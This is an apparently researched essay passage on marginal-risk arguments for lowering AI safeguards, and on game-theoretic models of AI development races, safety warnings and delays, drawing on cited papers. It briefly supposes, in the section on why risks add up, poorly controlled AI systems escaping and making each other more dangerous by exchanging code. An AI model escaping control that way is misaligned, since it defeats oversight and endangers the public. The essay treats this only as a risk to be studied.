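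These conditions are easier to meet for some safeguards than for others. If a filter blocks information that a popular, easy-to-use model gives to anyone who asks, removing it may change very little. The developer could remove that filter and keep its customer checks, its protection against theft and its filters for more advanced requests.

### Why accidents and loss of control add up

Accidents harm a system's own users, so a developer's safeguards still protect its users when a rival is careless. Williams and colleagues cite bad health advice and help with suicide attempts as examples of such accidents. Suppose the developer has 50 million users, and lowering its safeguards would raise the rate of serious harm from 1 to 4 per million users a year. The number of people harmed each year would rise from 50 to 200, regardless of how many the rival's system was harming. Only users who switched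 from the rival would have faced a similar risk anyway.

Loss of control does not depend on attackers choosing between models. Williams and colleagues note that if one poorly controlled system has a 1 percent chance of escaping, a second such system could double the probability of an escape. Escaped systems might also make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code. *marginal risk is bs*, a blog post that attacks the whole concept of marginal risk, compares AI companies to laboratories with poor biosecurity. If a laboratory has a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each month, its risk does not become acceptable because a second laboratory is just as careless. The second laboratory would raise the chance of a pandemic within a year from about 11 to 21 percent.

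The post acknowledges that simply adding the risks overstates the total. AI companies use similar technology, so their systems may all turn out safe or all turn out dangerous. Also, if two systems would each have caused the same catastrophe, the second adds nothing to the damage.

A commenter on the post shows how large this effect can be, using an example in which each developer has an 80 percent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and the first such AI has a 90 percent chance of being misaligned enough to do it. The probability of disaster is 72 percent with one developer, 86.4 percent with two and 89.3 percent with three. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points, mainly because disaster was already so likely. When the risks are independent and around 1 percent each, they barely overlap, so adding them gives nearly the right total.

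### A worked example

The risks from the earlier release example can also describe a choice about safeguards. The rival's released model again carries a 4 percent risk of catastrophe, and the developer's system carries 0.5 percent with its current safeguards and 2 percent with lower ones. Some of the catastrophes that the developer's system could cause would have happened anyway because of the rival's. Only the rest add to the total:

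total risk = rival's risk + own risk × share that would not have happened anyway

The table shows how the result depends on that share. In the last row, lowering the safeguards also lets attackers combine the two models, which creates a further independent risk of 1 percent.

| How the two systems' risks are related | Total with current safeguards | Total with lower safeguards | Increase (percentage points) |
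|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers would always use the weaker model | 4.00% | 4.00% | 0 |
| Half of the developer's catastrophes would have happened anyway | 4.25% | 5.00% | 0.75 |
| The risks are independent | 4.48% | 5.92% | 1.44 |
| Independent, and attackers can combine the models | 4.48% | 6.86% | 2.38 |

The developer's argument is correct in the first row, which describes misuse when attackers are well informed and can switch freely. Loss of control is usually closer to the third row. One system can pose both kinds of risk, so a developer needs to do the calculation separately for each kind.

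Williams and colleagues point out that a company also has to define a "meaningful" increase in total risk. If the developer in the example sets the limit at 0.1 percentage points, it would have to show that more than about 93 percent of the catastrophes its system might cause would have happened without it.

Lowering safeguards can also add risk if the developer has misjudged the rival. Suppose attackers always use the model with weaker safeguards, as the argument assumes, but there is a 30 percent chance that the rival's model is safer than the developer thinks, with a risk of only 0.5 percent. If it is, lowering safeguards makes the developer's model the weaker one, and total risk rises from 0.5 to 2 percent. On average, lowering them adds 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 percentage points of risk.

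A rival may later strengthen the filters on a closed model or withdraw it, and the developer's lower safeguards would then be what keeps total risk high. The argument that a rival already poses the same risk is therefore stronger when the rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall them. A developer that justifies lower safeguards by pointing to a closed model's weakness should be ready to restore its own as soon as the rival fixes the problem.

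### How small increases accumulate

Suppose ten companies each release a system that adds an independent 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9 percent, even if each company stays within its own limit. After a second round of similar releases, the combined risk is about 9.5 percent.

A post-AI baseline hides this growth because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. After ten releases, an eleventh company can still report that it adds only about half a point. If it instead compared the combined risk from all the systems with a pre-AI baseline, it would have to report that AI has raised the risk to 5.4 percent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

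Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one company weakens its safeguards and several others quickly follow. In both cases, the least careful company can set the standard for everyone. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Microsoft's framework on similar grounds. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what is already available, including open-weight models, so its risk assessment depends partly on how much risk other companies tolerate.

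A company can also make its marginal risk look smaller by releasing more often. A company that would reject a single upgrade adding 2 percentage points of risk could split it into four releases that add half a point each. *marginal risk is bs* suggests that limiting the increase per month instead of per release would close this loophole for a single company. But with ten companies, total risk could still rise about ten times as fast as the limit allows for one.

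*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that companies specify their baseline, publish more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Publishing figures for both pre-AI and post-AI baselines would show how the risk accumulates, but it would not by itself determine which company has to cut back.

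### How transport regulators use baselines

Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The designer of a new railway signalling system, for example, would have to show that it was at least as safe as the best comparable systems in use.

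GAMAB compares a new system with the state of the art and sets a minimum level of safety, which rises as the best systems improve. The AI companies' argument also relies on a comparison, but it compares a developer with a careless rival to justify weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

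Transport regulators also have a steadier baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against fixed criteria and a stable baseline, while AI developers use different baselines that keep changing. New signalling equipment also often replaces the old, so total risk stays about the same if both are equally safe. A new AI model usually adds to those already in use, so it can raise total risk even if it is just as safe as they are.

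### The companies' replies

AI companies have a serious answer to these criticisms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives it in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. The paper accepts that marginal risk can lead to "risk creep", and that an irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone. But it says that a fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023, could hold back a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards, and that one company may be unable to keep to it alone. Threats also change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

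The forum suggests that developers could commit to being at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information, publicly or privately, for others to do the same. This would make comparisons between developers more accurate. It would do less to limit the accumulation of risk across the industry, because each company can still add risk even if all of them have equally strict safeguards.

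Anthropic replies that society should care about the combined risk from all AI systems. It argues that if one company paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to reduce its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do. Its argument is partly about influence, like the arguments for staying at the frontier, and a developer can accept it without believing that its own safeguards are useless.

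Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and promises to acknowledge in them when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution to risk is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If marginal risk plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. OpenAI says it would lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming the facts about the rival's model, and would announce the change.

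These rules make it harder for a company to use the argument quietly, but they do not specify how to measure a rival's safeguards or how large an increase in total risk is too large.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, view the new policy fairly favourably. They agree that one company cannot solve the problem alone, and they think Anthropic should admit this rather than retain a promise it would not follow. They argue that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to claim that its marginal increase in risk was small even if it was not, because that would have allowed it to avoid a pause. But the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and the new policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances.

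METR's access to Anthropic since October could provide some of the missing scrutiny. An evaluator inside one company can check that company's claims about its own models, but it also needs access to a rival to check a claim that the rival's safeguards are weaker.

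## Predicting how rivals will respond

An early release can lower total risk if it makes a rival much less likely to release its own system, or makes that system much safer. Game theorists try to predict such responses from what each company stands to gain or lose. Their models are so simple that one assumption often determines the result. A developer should therefore find that assumption before relying on a model.

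### Telling which game is being played

In the two made-up games below, a developer and its rival each decide whether to be careful, by finishing their tests and keeping strong safeguards, or careless. The developer's payoff comes first. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier example in which both companies released early:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
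| **Developer is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer is careless** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Carelessness pays whatever the rival does. Changing the 4 to a 2 turns this into a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Developer is careless** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the developer does best by matching its rival. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful has an expected value of 3p, and being careless has an expected value of 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Being careful is therefore better if p is above one half. There are two equilibria, one with both companies careful and one with both careless.

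How much a company gains by being careless alone depends largely on how dangerous its system is. Suppose a company that is careless alone gets 5 if nothing goes wrong and 0 after a disaster. Being careless alone is then worth an average of 4 if the chance of disaster is 20 percent, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and 2 if the chance is 60 percent, as in the stag hunt. If the other payoffs stay the same, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at 40 percent.

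Evidence about safety therefore helps a developer work out which game it is in. If the game is a stag hunt, evidence about the rival then helps the developer choose what to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a perfect forecast of the rival's choice would not change which option is best for the developer.

A developer can identify which game it is in by asking what it would do if it knew the rival would be careful, and if it knew the rival would be careless. If it would be careless in both cases, it may be in a prisoner's dilemma. But if both companies also prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, the game is "Deadlock". According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post, this can happen when the risk of doom is very low and the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing. The developer should then repeat the exercise for the rival, whose payoffs may be different.

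*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) calculates how risky unsafe development must be before two companies racing for one large, near-term prize would both do better being safe. An unsafe company develops s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of losing everything. If both companies are unsafe, they share the prize s times sooner, and each keeps its share with probability 1 − p. Both would do better being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent if unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast.

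In the model, companies copy whichever strategy has done better, and safe behaviour spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. When p is between 33 and 78 percent, the companies would be better off behaving safely but end up behaving unsafely. Without the small gains along the way, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma from 33 to 67 percent and a stag hunt above that. At 78 percent, they are in the same proportions as in the second table.

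These are very high risks. In the model, racing at a risk of a few percent is better for both companies, but this counts only the companies' payoffs, not everyone else's losses. The result also depends on the prize being large and near. If the race is long and companies earn enough along the way, safe behaviour spreads at much lower risks.

### How much safety a leader keeps

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, introduced a model that many later papers build on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and four quantities determine what happens:

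- **Capability** (c) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), with every value equally likely.
- **Safety** (s) is a number from 0 to 1 that each team chooses. It is the probability that the team's AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins.
- **Score** is capability minus safety, c − s, because precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score wins.
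- **Enmity** (e) is how bad a team thinks it would be for another team to succeed, from 0 (no worse than succeeding itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

A team gets 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 1 − e if another team wins with a safe AI, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win and avoid disaster with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. If the laggard stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e) × s to the laggard. The laggard has no reason to overtake if

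(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader therefore keeps a safety level of Δ ÷ e, or full safety if its lead (Δ) is at least as large as the enmity (e). This is the highest level that doesn't tempt the laggard to overtake, and a lower one would add danger without benefiting the leader.

For example, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6 keeps a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster. The laggard could overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because staying behind is already worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the lead doubled to 0.6 or the enmity halved to 0.3, the leader could be completely safe and the laggard would still gain nothing by overtaking.

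Enmity depends partly on what the winner does with its gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every company to donate part of any enormous profits. Suppose the promised share is half, and companies consider the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Under the paper's formula, an enmity of 0.6 then has the same effect as one of 0.375, and the leader in the example keeps a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

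In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety only once, but real companies can watch each other and adjust over time, as companies do in the models from papers such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and *Racing to Ruin* (2026).

### Why knowing more about a rival can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table gives the probability of disaster that their formulas imply for two teams with an enmity of 1. The higher μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

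| Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether it is strong, weak or in a close race, so it has the least reason to cut safety. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If teams know everyone's capability, even a very strong leader cuts safety when its rival is close behind. Doubling μ reduces the chance that two teams are both weak by three quarters, but reduces the chance that they are close by only about half. This is why full information is the most dangerous case in the last two rows.

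Openness about capability can reduce the risk of disaster if enmity between teams is low and skill matters little. With enmity (e) and the importance of skill (μ) both at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 67 percent when teams know everyone's capability and 78 percent when they know only their own.

In this model the highest score always wins, so in a close race a tiny cut in safety can decide the outcome. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption and let luck play a part. In their model of two states, the probability that a state wins is

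1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × performance lead))

Performance is capability minus safety, as in Armstrong's score. The race's "decisiveness", m, determines how much a performance lead raises a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, that chance is 55 percent if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5 and 98 percent if m is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that know each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart but cut safety if they are close. In the paper's main example, the race is safer with this knowledge than if each state knows only its own capabilities, unless decisiveness (m) is above about 6, where the harm from close races outweighs the benefit.

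Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. But the US Air Force already believed it was far behind, and the country built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. When the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the United States was close behind and launched its own within four months. By contrast, countries such as Argentina and Brazil are technically able to build nuclear weapons but choose not to race, because everyone knows how far behind they are. A country that believes it is behind may therefore speed up or stay out of the race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that it can predict what a rival will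 do.

AI companies publish test scores, so they know roughly how close they are to each other. Whether this knowledge is dangerous depends on how much a small lead is worth. Launching an ordinary product first is probably not very decisive, since customers can switch when a better model appears. A lead in AI that speeds up AI research could be much more decisive, because the leader could use it to get further ahead.

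In the basic versions of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter too, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own care. The second case is closer to the situation of AI companies, because they often all release their systems.

### Laggards, and safety gains spent on speed

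In Armstrong's model, a race is most dangerous when it is close. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) finds that a race can instead become safer when the laggard catches up. In its model, two states gradually learn more about a technology, and in each period they can deploy it or wait until they understand it better.

If enmity is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is close to the leader's level, it will cut corners on safety because this may be its best chance of winning. In that case, catching up makes it more cautious. A laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), also found that players who were behind made more unsafe choices than those who were ahead.

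A developer that releases early to discourage a rival may get the opposite result. A rival that is far behind may give up, but one that is only slightly behind and badly wants to win may rush if it still has a real chance of winning with technology it does not fully understand.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that companies or states can use safety improvements to move faster. Suppose a company uses a weaker version of its system, with a 2 percent risk of disaster, because the strongest version carries a 10 percent risk. Researchers then cut the strongest version's risk to 5 percent, and the company judges that low enough and switches. The strongest version is safer than before, but the company's risk has risen from 2 to 5 percent. If the researchers had cut the strongest version's risk to 1 percent, the company could have switched and still reduced its risk.

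A company that gets a new safety technique may respond by using a more capable but riskier system, which economists call risk compensation. This can happen only if the company was holding back because of the danger, since a company already using its strongest system would become safer. A developer that shares a safety technique with a rival should therefore ask whether the rival has a stronger system it has so far considered too dangerous to use.

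### How the number of rivals changes the race

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed makes a company more likely to build AGI first but leaves less to make it safe. If the same total resources are spread across more companies, the companies spend a larger share on speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. A merger could therefore reduce the risk of disaster.

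In this model, giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster once AGI arrives. The effect on risk reverses at the critical market size, above which companies race at an expected loss. The results depend on a direct trade-off between speed and safety, and would be weaker if the same research improved both, for instance by making a system more reliable.

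*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model that leads to a different conclusion about the number of competitors. Its players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. They all choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player's incentives determine whether that level can be an equilibrium. The main danger comes from having two competitors instead of one, and adding more makes the players less reckless. This model and the one Polborn developed with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda differ in how competition creates danger, so a developer cannot predict the effect of a new competitor just by counting companies.

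The results of Armstrong's model are also mixed, since adding teams can raise or lower the probability of disaster. With an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 4 and full information, the probability is 23 percent for two teams and 45 percent for five. But if teams know only their own capabilities and the maximum is 10, the probability falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because the winner of a larger group is less likely to have low capability.

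A release can also make a rival wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. If they expect a large advantage from being first, they may instead deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar. Before predicting that a rival will rush, a developer should therefore ask whether the rival would gain more from being first or from seeing what went wrong with another company's system.

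### When self-interest favours a pause

In Armstrong's model, a disaster can be worse for a team than a rival's victory by at most the value of victory itself. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this limit and find that a country may want to pause work on superintelligence for selfish reasons. They cite several earlier papers that describe the race as a problem of trust, and say that RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* combines the two views in one model.

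Roussel and colleagues consider two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if that state wins, and pausing carries none. If both make the same choice, the probability that the state in front wins is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is a state's lead over its rival, and σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. Luck matters more when σ is higher. If neither state leads and σ is 0.1, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

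A state's choice then depends on C, the cost of a catastrophe compared with the value of winning safely. Let r be the risk from racing, W the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1), and L the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. A state does best to pause if the other state also pauses when

C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − exp(−r/σ)) × L − 1

It does best to pause even if the other state races when

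C ≥ ((1 − r) × W ÷ r) × (exp(r/σ) − 1) × L − 1

The table shows what these formulas give for two states that are level.

| Situation | Pause if the other state pauses when C is above | Pause whatever the other state does when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), little luck (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps some benefits (W = 0.7), little luck (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), more luck (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

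In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each state will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. Above 8.9 times, both pause even without trust. Sharing the benefits or adding luck to the race makes a pause easier to reach, as do lower enmity and a less decisive race in the earlier models.

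A leader's pause may not persuade a laggard to pause too. Suppose the winner takes all, σ is 0.1, and one state has a lead of 0.2, which gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard does best to race. The laggard would join the pause only if a catastrophe were more than about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good.

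The result holds only if catastrophe is bad enough and racing is risky enough. If racing carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 percent, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. The model also makes pausing more attractive by assuming that if both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize with no risk of catastrophe. That assumption fits careful development better than a lasting ban, which would leave both states without the prize.

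Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and government summits. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not that any state now values avoiding a catastrophe several times as much as the gains from winning.

Companies may be harder to persuade than states. As in the earlier example, a developer that can lose only its own worth may count a catastrophe as a much smaller loss than society does. It could then rationally race where a state would pause.

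### When a safety warning speeds up a rival

The models discussed so far take what competitors know about each other as given. Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) groups *The simple game theory of AI race* (Biais, Landier and Vives, 2026) with similar models, in which gaps in what companies can observe are fixed in advance and affect how much risk they take. In Ding's own model, a company chooses whether to reveal information.

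In Ding's model, a company finds proof that its system has a dangerous ability and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning lets defenders protect themselves, for example by fixing vulnerable software. A rival also learns from the warning that rushing is more dangerous than it thought, which is a reason to slow down. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the rival also learns that the company may be ahead, which is a reason to speed up.

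In Ding's numerical example, the rival gains 10 from speeding up if the company is ahead and nothing otherwise. Either way, it loses 3 directly and another 3 because of the proven danger, so speeding up is worthwhile if the chance that the company is ahead exceeds 60 percent. Among all companies with such a finding, 70 percent are ahead, so if they all published a warning, the rival would always speed up.

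But companies can stay silent. Those that are ahead lose more when a rival speeds up to catch them, so they publish warnings less often, which makes a warning weaker evidence of a lead. If the rival always sped up after a warning, so few leading companies would publish that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. The rival therefore speeds up only some of the time. How often depends on how much a company benefits from publishing, including its own protection from an accident and any outside reward, such as good publicity or a government subsidy.

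| Company's benefit from publishing | Chance that a warning speeds up the rival | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 100% | +0.077 |

A modest reward for publishing warnings helps because it produces more of them, but a large one does harm because the rival speeds up so often that this outweighs the protection. Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident in this model, because a company publishes only to protect itself from an accident that would also hurt its rival. It stays silent if it expects the warning to make an accident more likely. That guarantee fails if the warning mainly protects the company's own users while the rival's haste endangers everyone else.

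A private channel for warning defenders can help a great deal, even if it protects them somewhat less than a public warning. When the example with a benefit of 4 includes such a channel, the chance that a public warning speeds up the rival falls from 61 to 8 percent, and the reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. If the rival reacted strongly to public warnings, leading companies would all use the private channel, so a public warning would no longer be a sign that a company is ahead.

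These results depend on the rival believing it can still catch up. If the lead looked too large, a warning would discourage the rival instead. Ding also assumes that a warning directly reveals only the danger, not how good the system is. Real announcements often reveal both. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could find serious software weaknesses, it also published the model's test results. OpenAI's announcement about Astra's Critical rating likewise described what the model could do.

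Some evidence suggests that companies react quickly to news of a rival's progress. OpenAI said it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours were about mathematics, though, and involved no safety warning. After Anthropic's April warning, OpenAI expanded its programme giving trusted users cybersecurity access, but Ding notes that nobody can tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Giving defenders more access is also not the same as racing. To find out whether a warning had sped up a rival, an outsider would need to compare the rival's training and launch dates with its plans from before the warning.

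## Deciding how long to wait

Most of the games in the previous section give each company a single choice. A developer that holds a system back can reconsider every month, so it must also decide how long to wait. Waiting can be valuable because the developer can make the system safer, learn more about it and still release it later. Economists call this the option value of waiting. This value shrinks if a rival may take the market in the meantime.

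### How a rival shortens the wait

Suppose the developer would gain 10 units from a safe release and lose 200 from a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 4 percent today, and safety work halves it every three months. If p is the risk at the time of release, the release has an expected value of 10 × (1 − p) − 200p, or 10 − 210p. That is 1.6 today, 5.8 in three months and 7.9 in six.

A rival may also release first and take the whole market. If there is a 10 percent chance of this each month, a plan to wait three months is worth 0.9³ × 5.8 = 4.2. The best plan is to wait four months, which is worth 4.4.

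The middle column of the table shows the best wait if a developer that comes second loses only the market. In the right-hand column, the rival's release also carries a 4 percent risk of a catastrophe in which the developer would lose 200, and the developer can prevent that release by going first. The risk in brackets is the developer's own risk when it releases.

| Chance each month that the rival goes first | Best wait if the rival's system is harmless | Best wait if the rival's system is dangerous |
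|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 months (0.4%) | 8 months (0.6%) |
| 10% | 4 months (1.6%) | 2 months (2.5%) |
| 30% | 1 month (3.2%) | Release now (4%) |

As in the earlier total-risk calculation, the danger of the rival's system matters only if the developer's release would stop the rival from releasing it. Otherwise, the middle column gives the best waiting times.

Economists worked out much of this for ordinary research projects. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) considers a firm that can make an irreversible investment in winning a patent whose value rises and falls unpredictably. The firm should wait until the expected value exceeds the cost by some margin, because waiting may help it avoid a bad investment. Under the paper's formula, a firm without competitors should wait until the expected value is twice the cost if the interest rate is 4 percent, expected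 growth is zero and volatility is 20 percent a year. At 40 percent volatility, it should wait until the expected value is 3.7 times the cost.

If two identical firms can invest and the first to do so takes everything, each wants to move just before the other. This eliminates the value of waiting, so one of them invests as soon as the expected value barely exceeds the cost.

But competition can also lengthen the wait. In Weeds's main model, investing only starts the research, so a firm that starts second can still win the patent. Each firm knows that if it starts, the other will soon follow, and under some conditions both wait longer than a firm without competitors would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one of them sprints. A developer might hold back for the same reason if releasing its system would set off a race it could easily lose.

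A limited release can preserve some of a developer's option to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of businesses adopting AI, reduces the value of waiting and the value of running a pilot by separate amounts to account for competition. The case for deploying early is stronger when a business can learn what it needs only from full use, while a pilot makes more sense if it can provide that learning. A developer that wants to release its system in order to learn from users should therefore ask whether a few hundred vetted users could teach it the same things.

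### What a month of delay buys

The example above assumes that safety work reliably halves the risk every three months, but nobody knows the real rate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much depends on it.

In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. It promises to keep the monthly hazard of catastrophe below a ceiling and to reach no milestone more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. The numbers come mostly from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without protection, the hazard from the final AI model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it 5.8 times. Even if the lab put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the lab would need at least 17.2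 months.

Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the lab may delay by up to 12 more, so it has 30 months in total. It can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes. In practice the threshold is somewhat higher, because development also needs computing power.

One way to use the delay is to work only on safety at first and then follow the original development path. This works because the lab's computing power quadruples each year. A lab that starts a year late can develop at the original speed with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety. If research is just productive enough for the lab to keep both promises under this plan, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

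A delay can also add risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds to the first danger and leaves the second unchanged unless safety research reduces it. So if a developer keeps using its system internally during a delay, the delay lowers total risk only if the safety work reduces later risks by more than the delay adds. Bostrom (2026) also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

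### Why a bigger disaster may not slow the race

One might expect companies to wait longer when a mistake would be more catastrophic. Tan argues that they won't if the catastrophe would hit everyone equally. Tan published the model in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. It has two players, which Tan describes as states, and each can deploy artificial general intelligence first or let the other do so. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

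- V is the value of the prize.
- S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower.
- π is the probability that the deployed system is safe.
- D is the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe.
- I is the leader's investment cost.

leader's payoff = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower's payoff = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, appears in both lines. It therefore cancels out when a player compares them, and leading is better whenever

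V > I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π)

Suppose the prize is 15, the investment cost is 9, the system is safe with probability 0.9 and the follower gets no share.

| | Catastrophe costs each player 100 | Catastrophe costs each player 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's payoff** | −5.5 | −95.5 |
| **Follower's payoff** | −10 | −100 |
| **Advantage of leading** | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Both players would be better off if nobody deployed, since each would then get 0. But if each believes the other is about to deploy, each prefers to go first, however large the catastrophe. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes in which players deploy at an expected loss. In the example, it runs from 10 to about 21 if each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, and from 10 to about 121 if each loses 1,000. A larger catastrophe therefore widens the range.

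The size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability cancels only partly. If π fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the prize would have to be worth more than 15, instead of more than 10, for leading to be better, because the leader would be less likely to collect it. Evidence that a system is unsafe can therefore delay deployment in Tan's model, but only by making the prize less certain.

The prospect of a larger disaster can lead a developer to deploy sooner if it trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.85. Leading then has an extra advantage of D × (0.9 − 0.85), where D is the harm from a catastrophe. This advantage, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is 5 if D is 100 and 50 if D is 1,000. A developer that believed its rival's system was safer would instead have a reason to hold back,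 which would also grow with D. The decision can therefore depend on a comparison of safeguards that the developer usually cannot make reliably.

Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens everyone, would slow the race. A warning shot would raise estimates of D, which cancels out, and could increase the saviour premium. Tan thinks it would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

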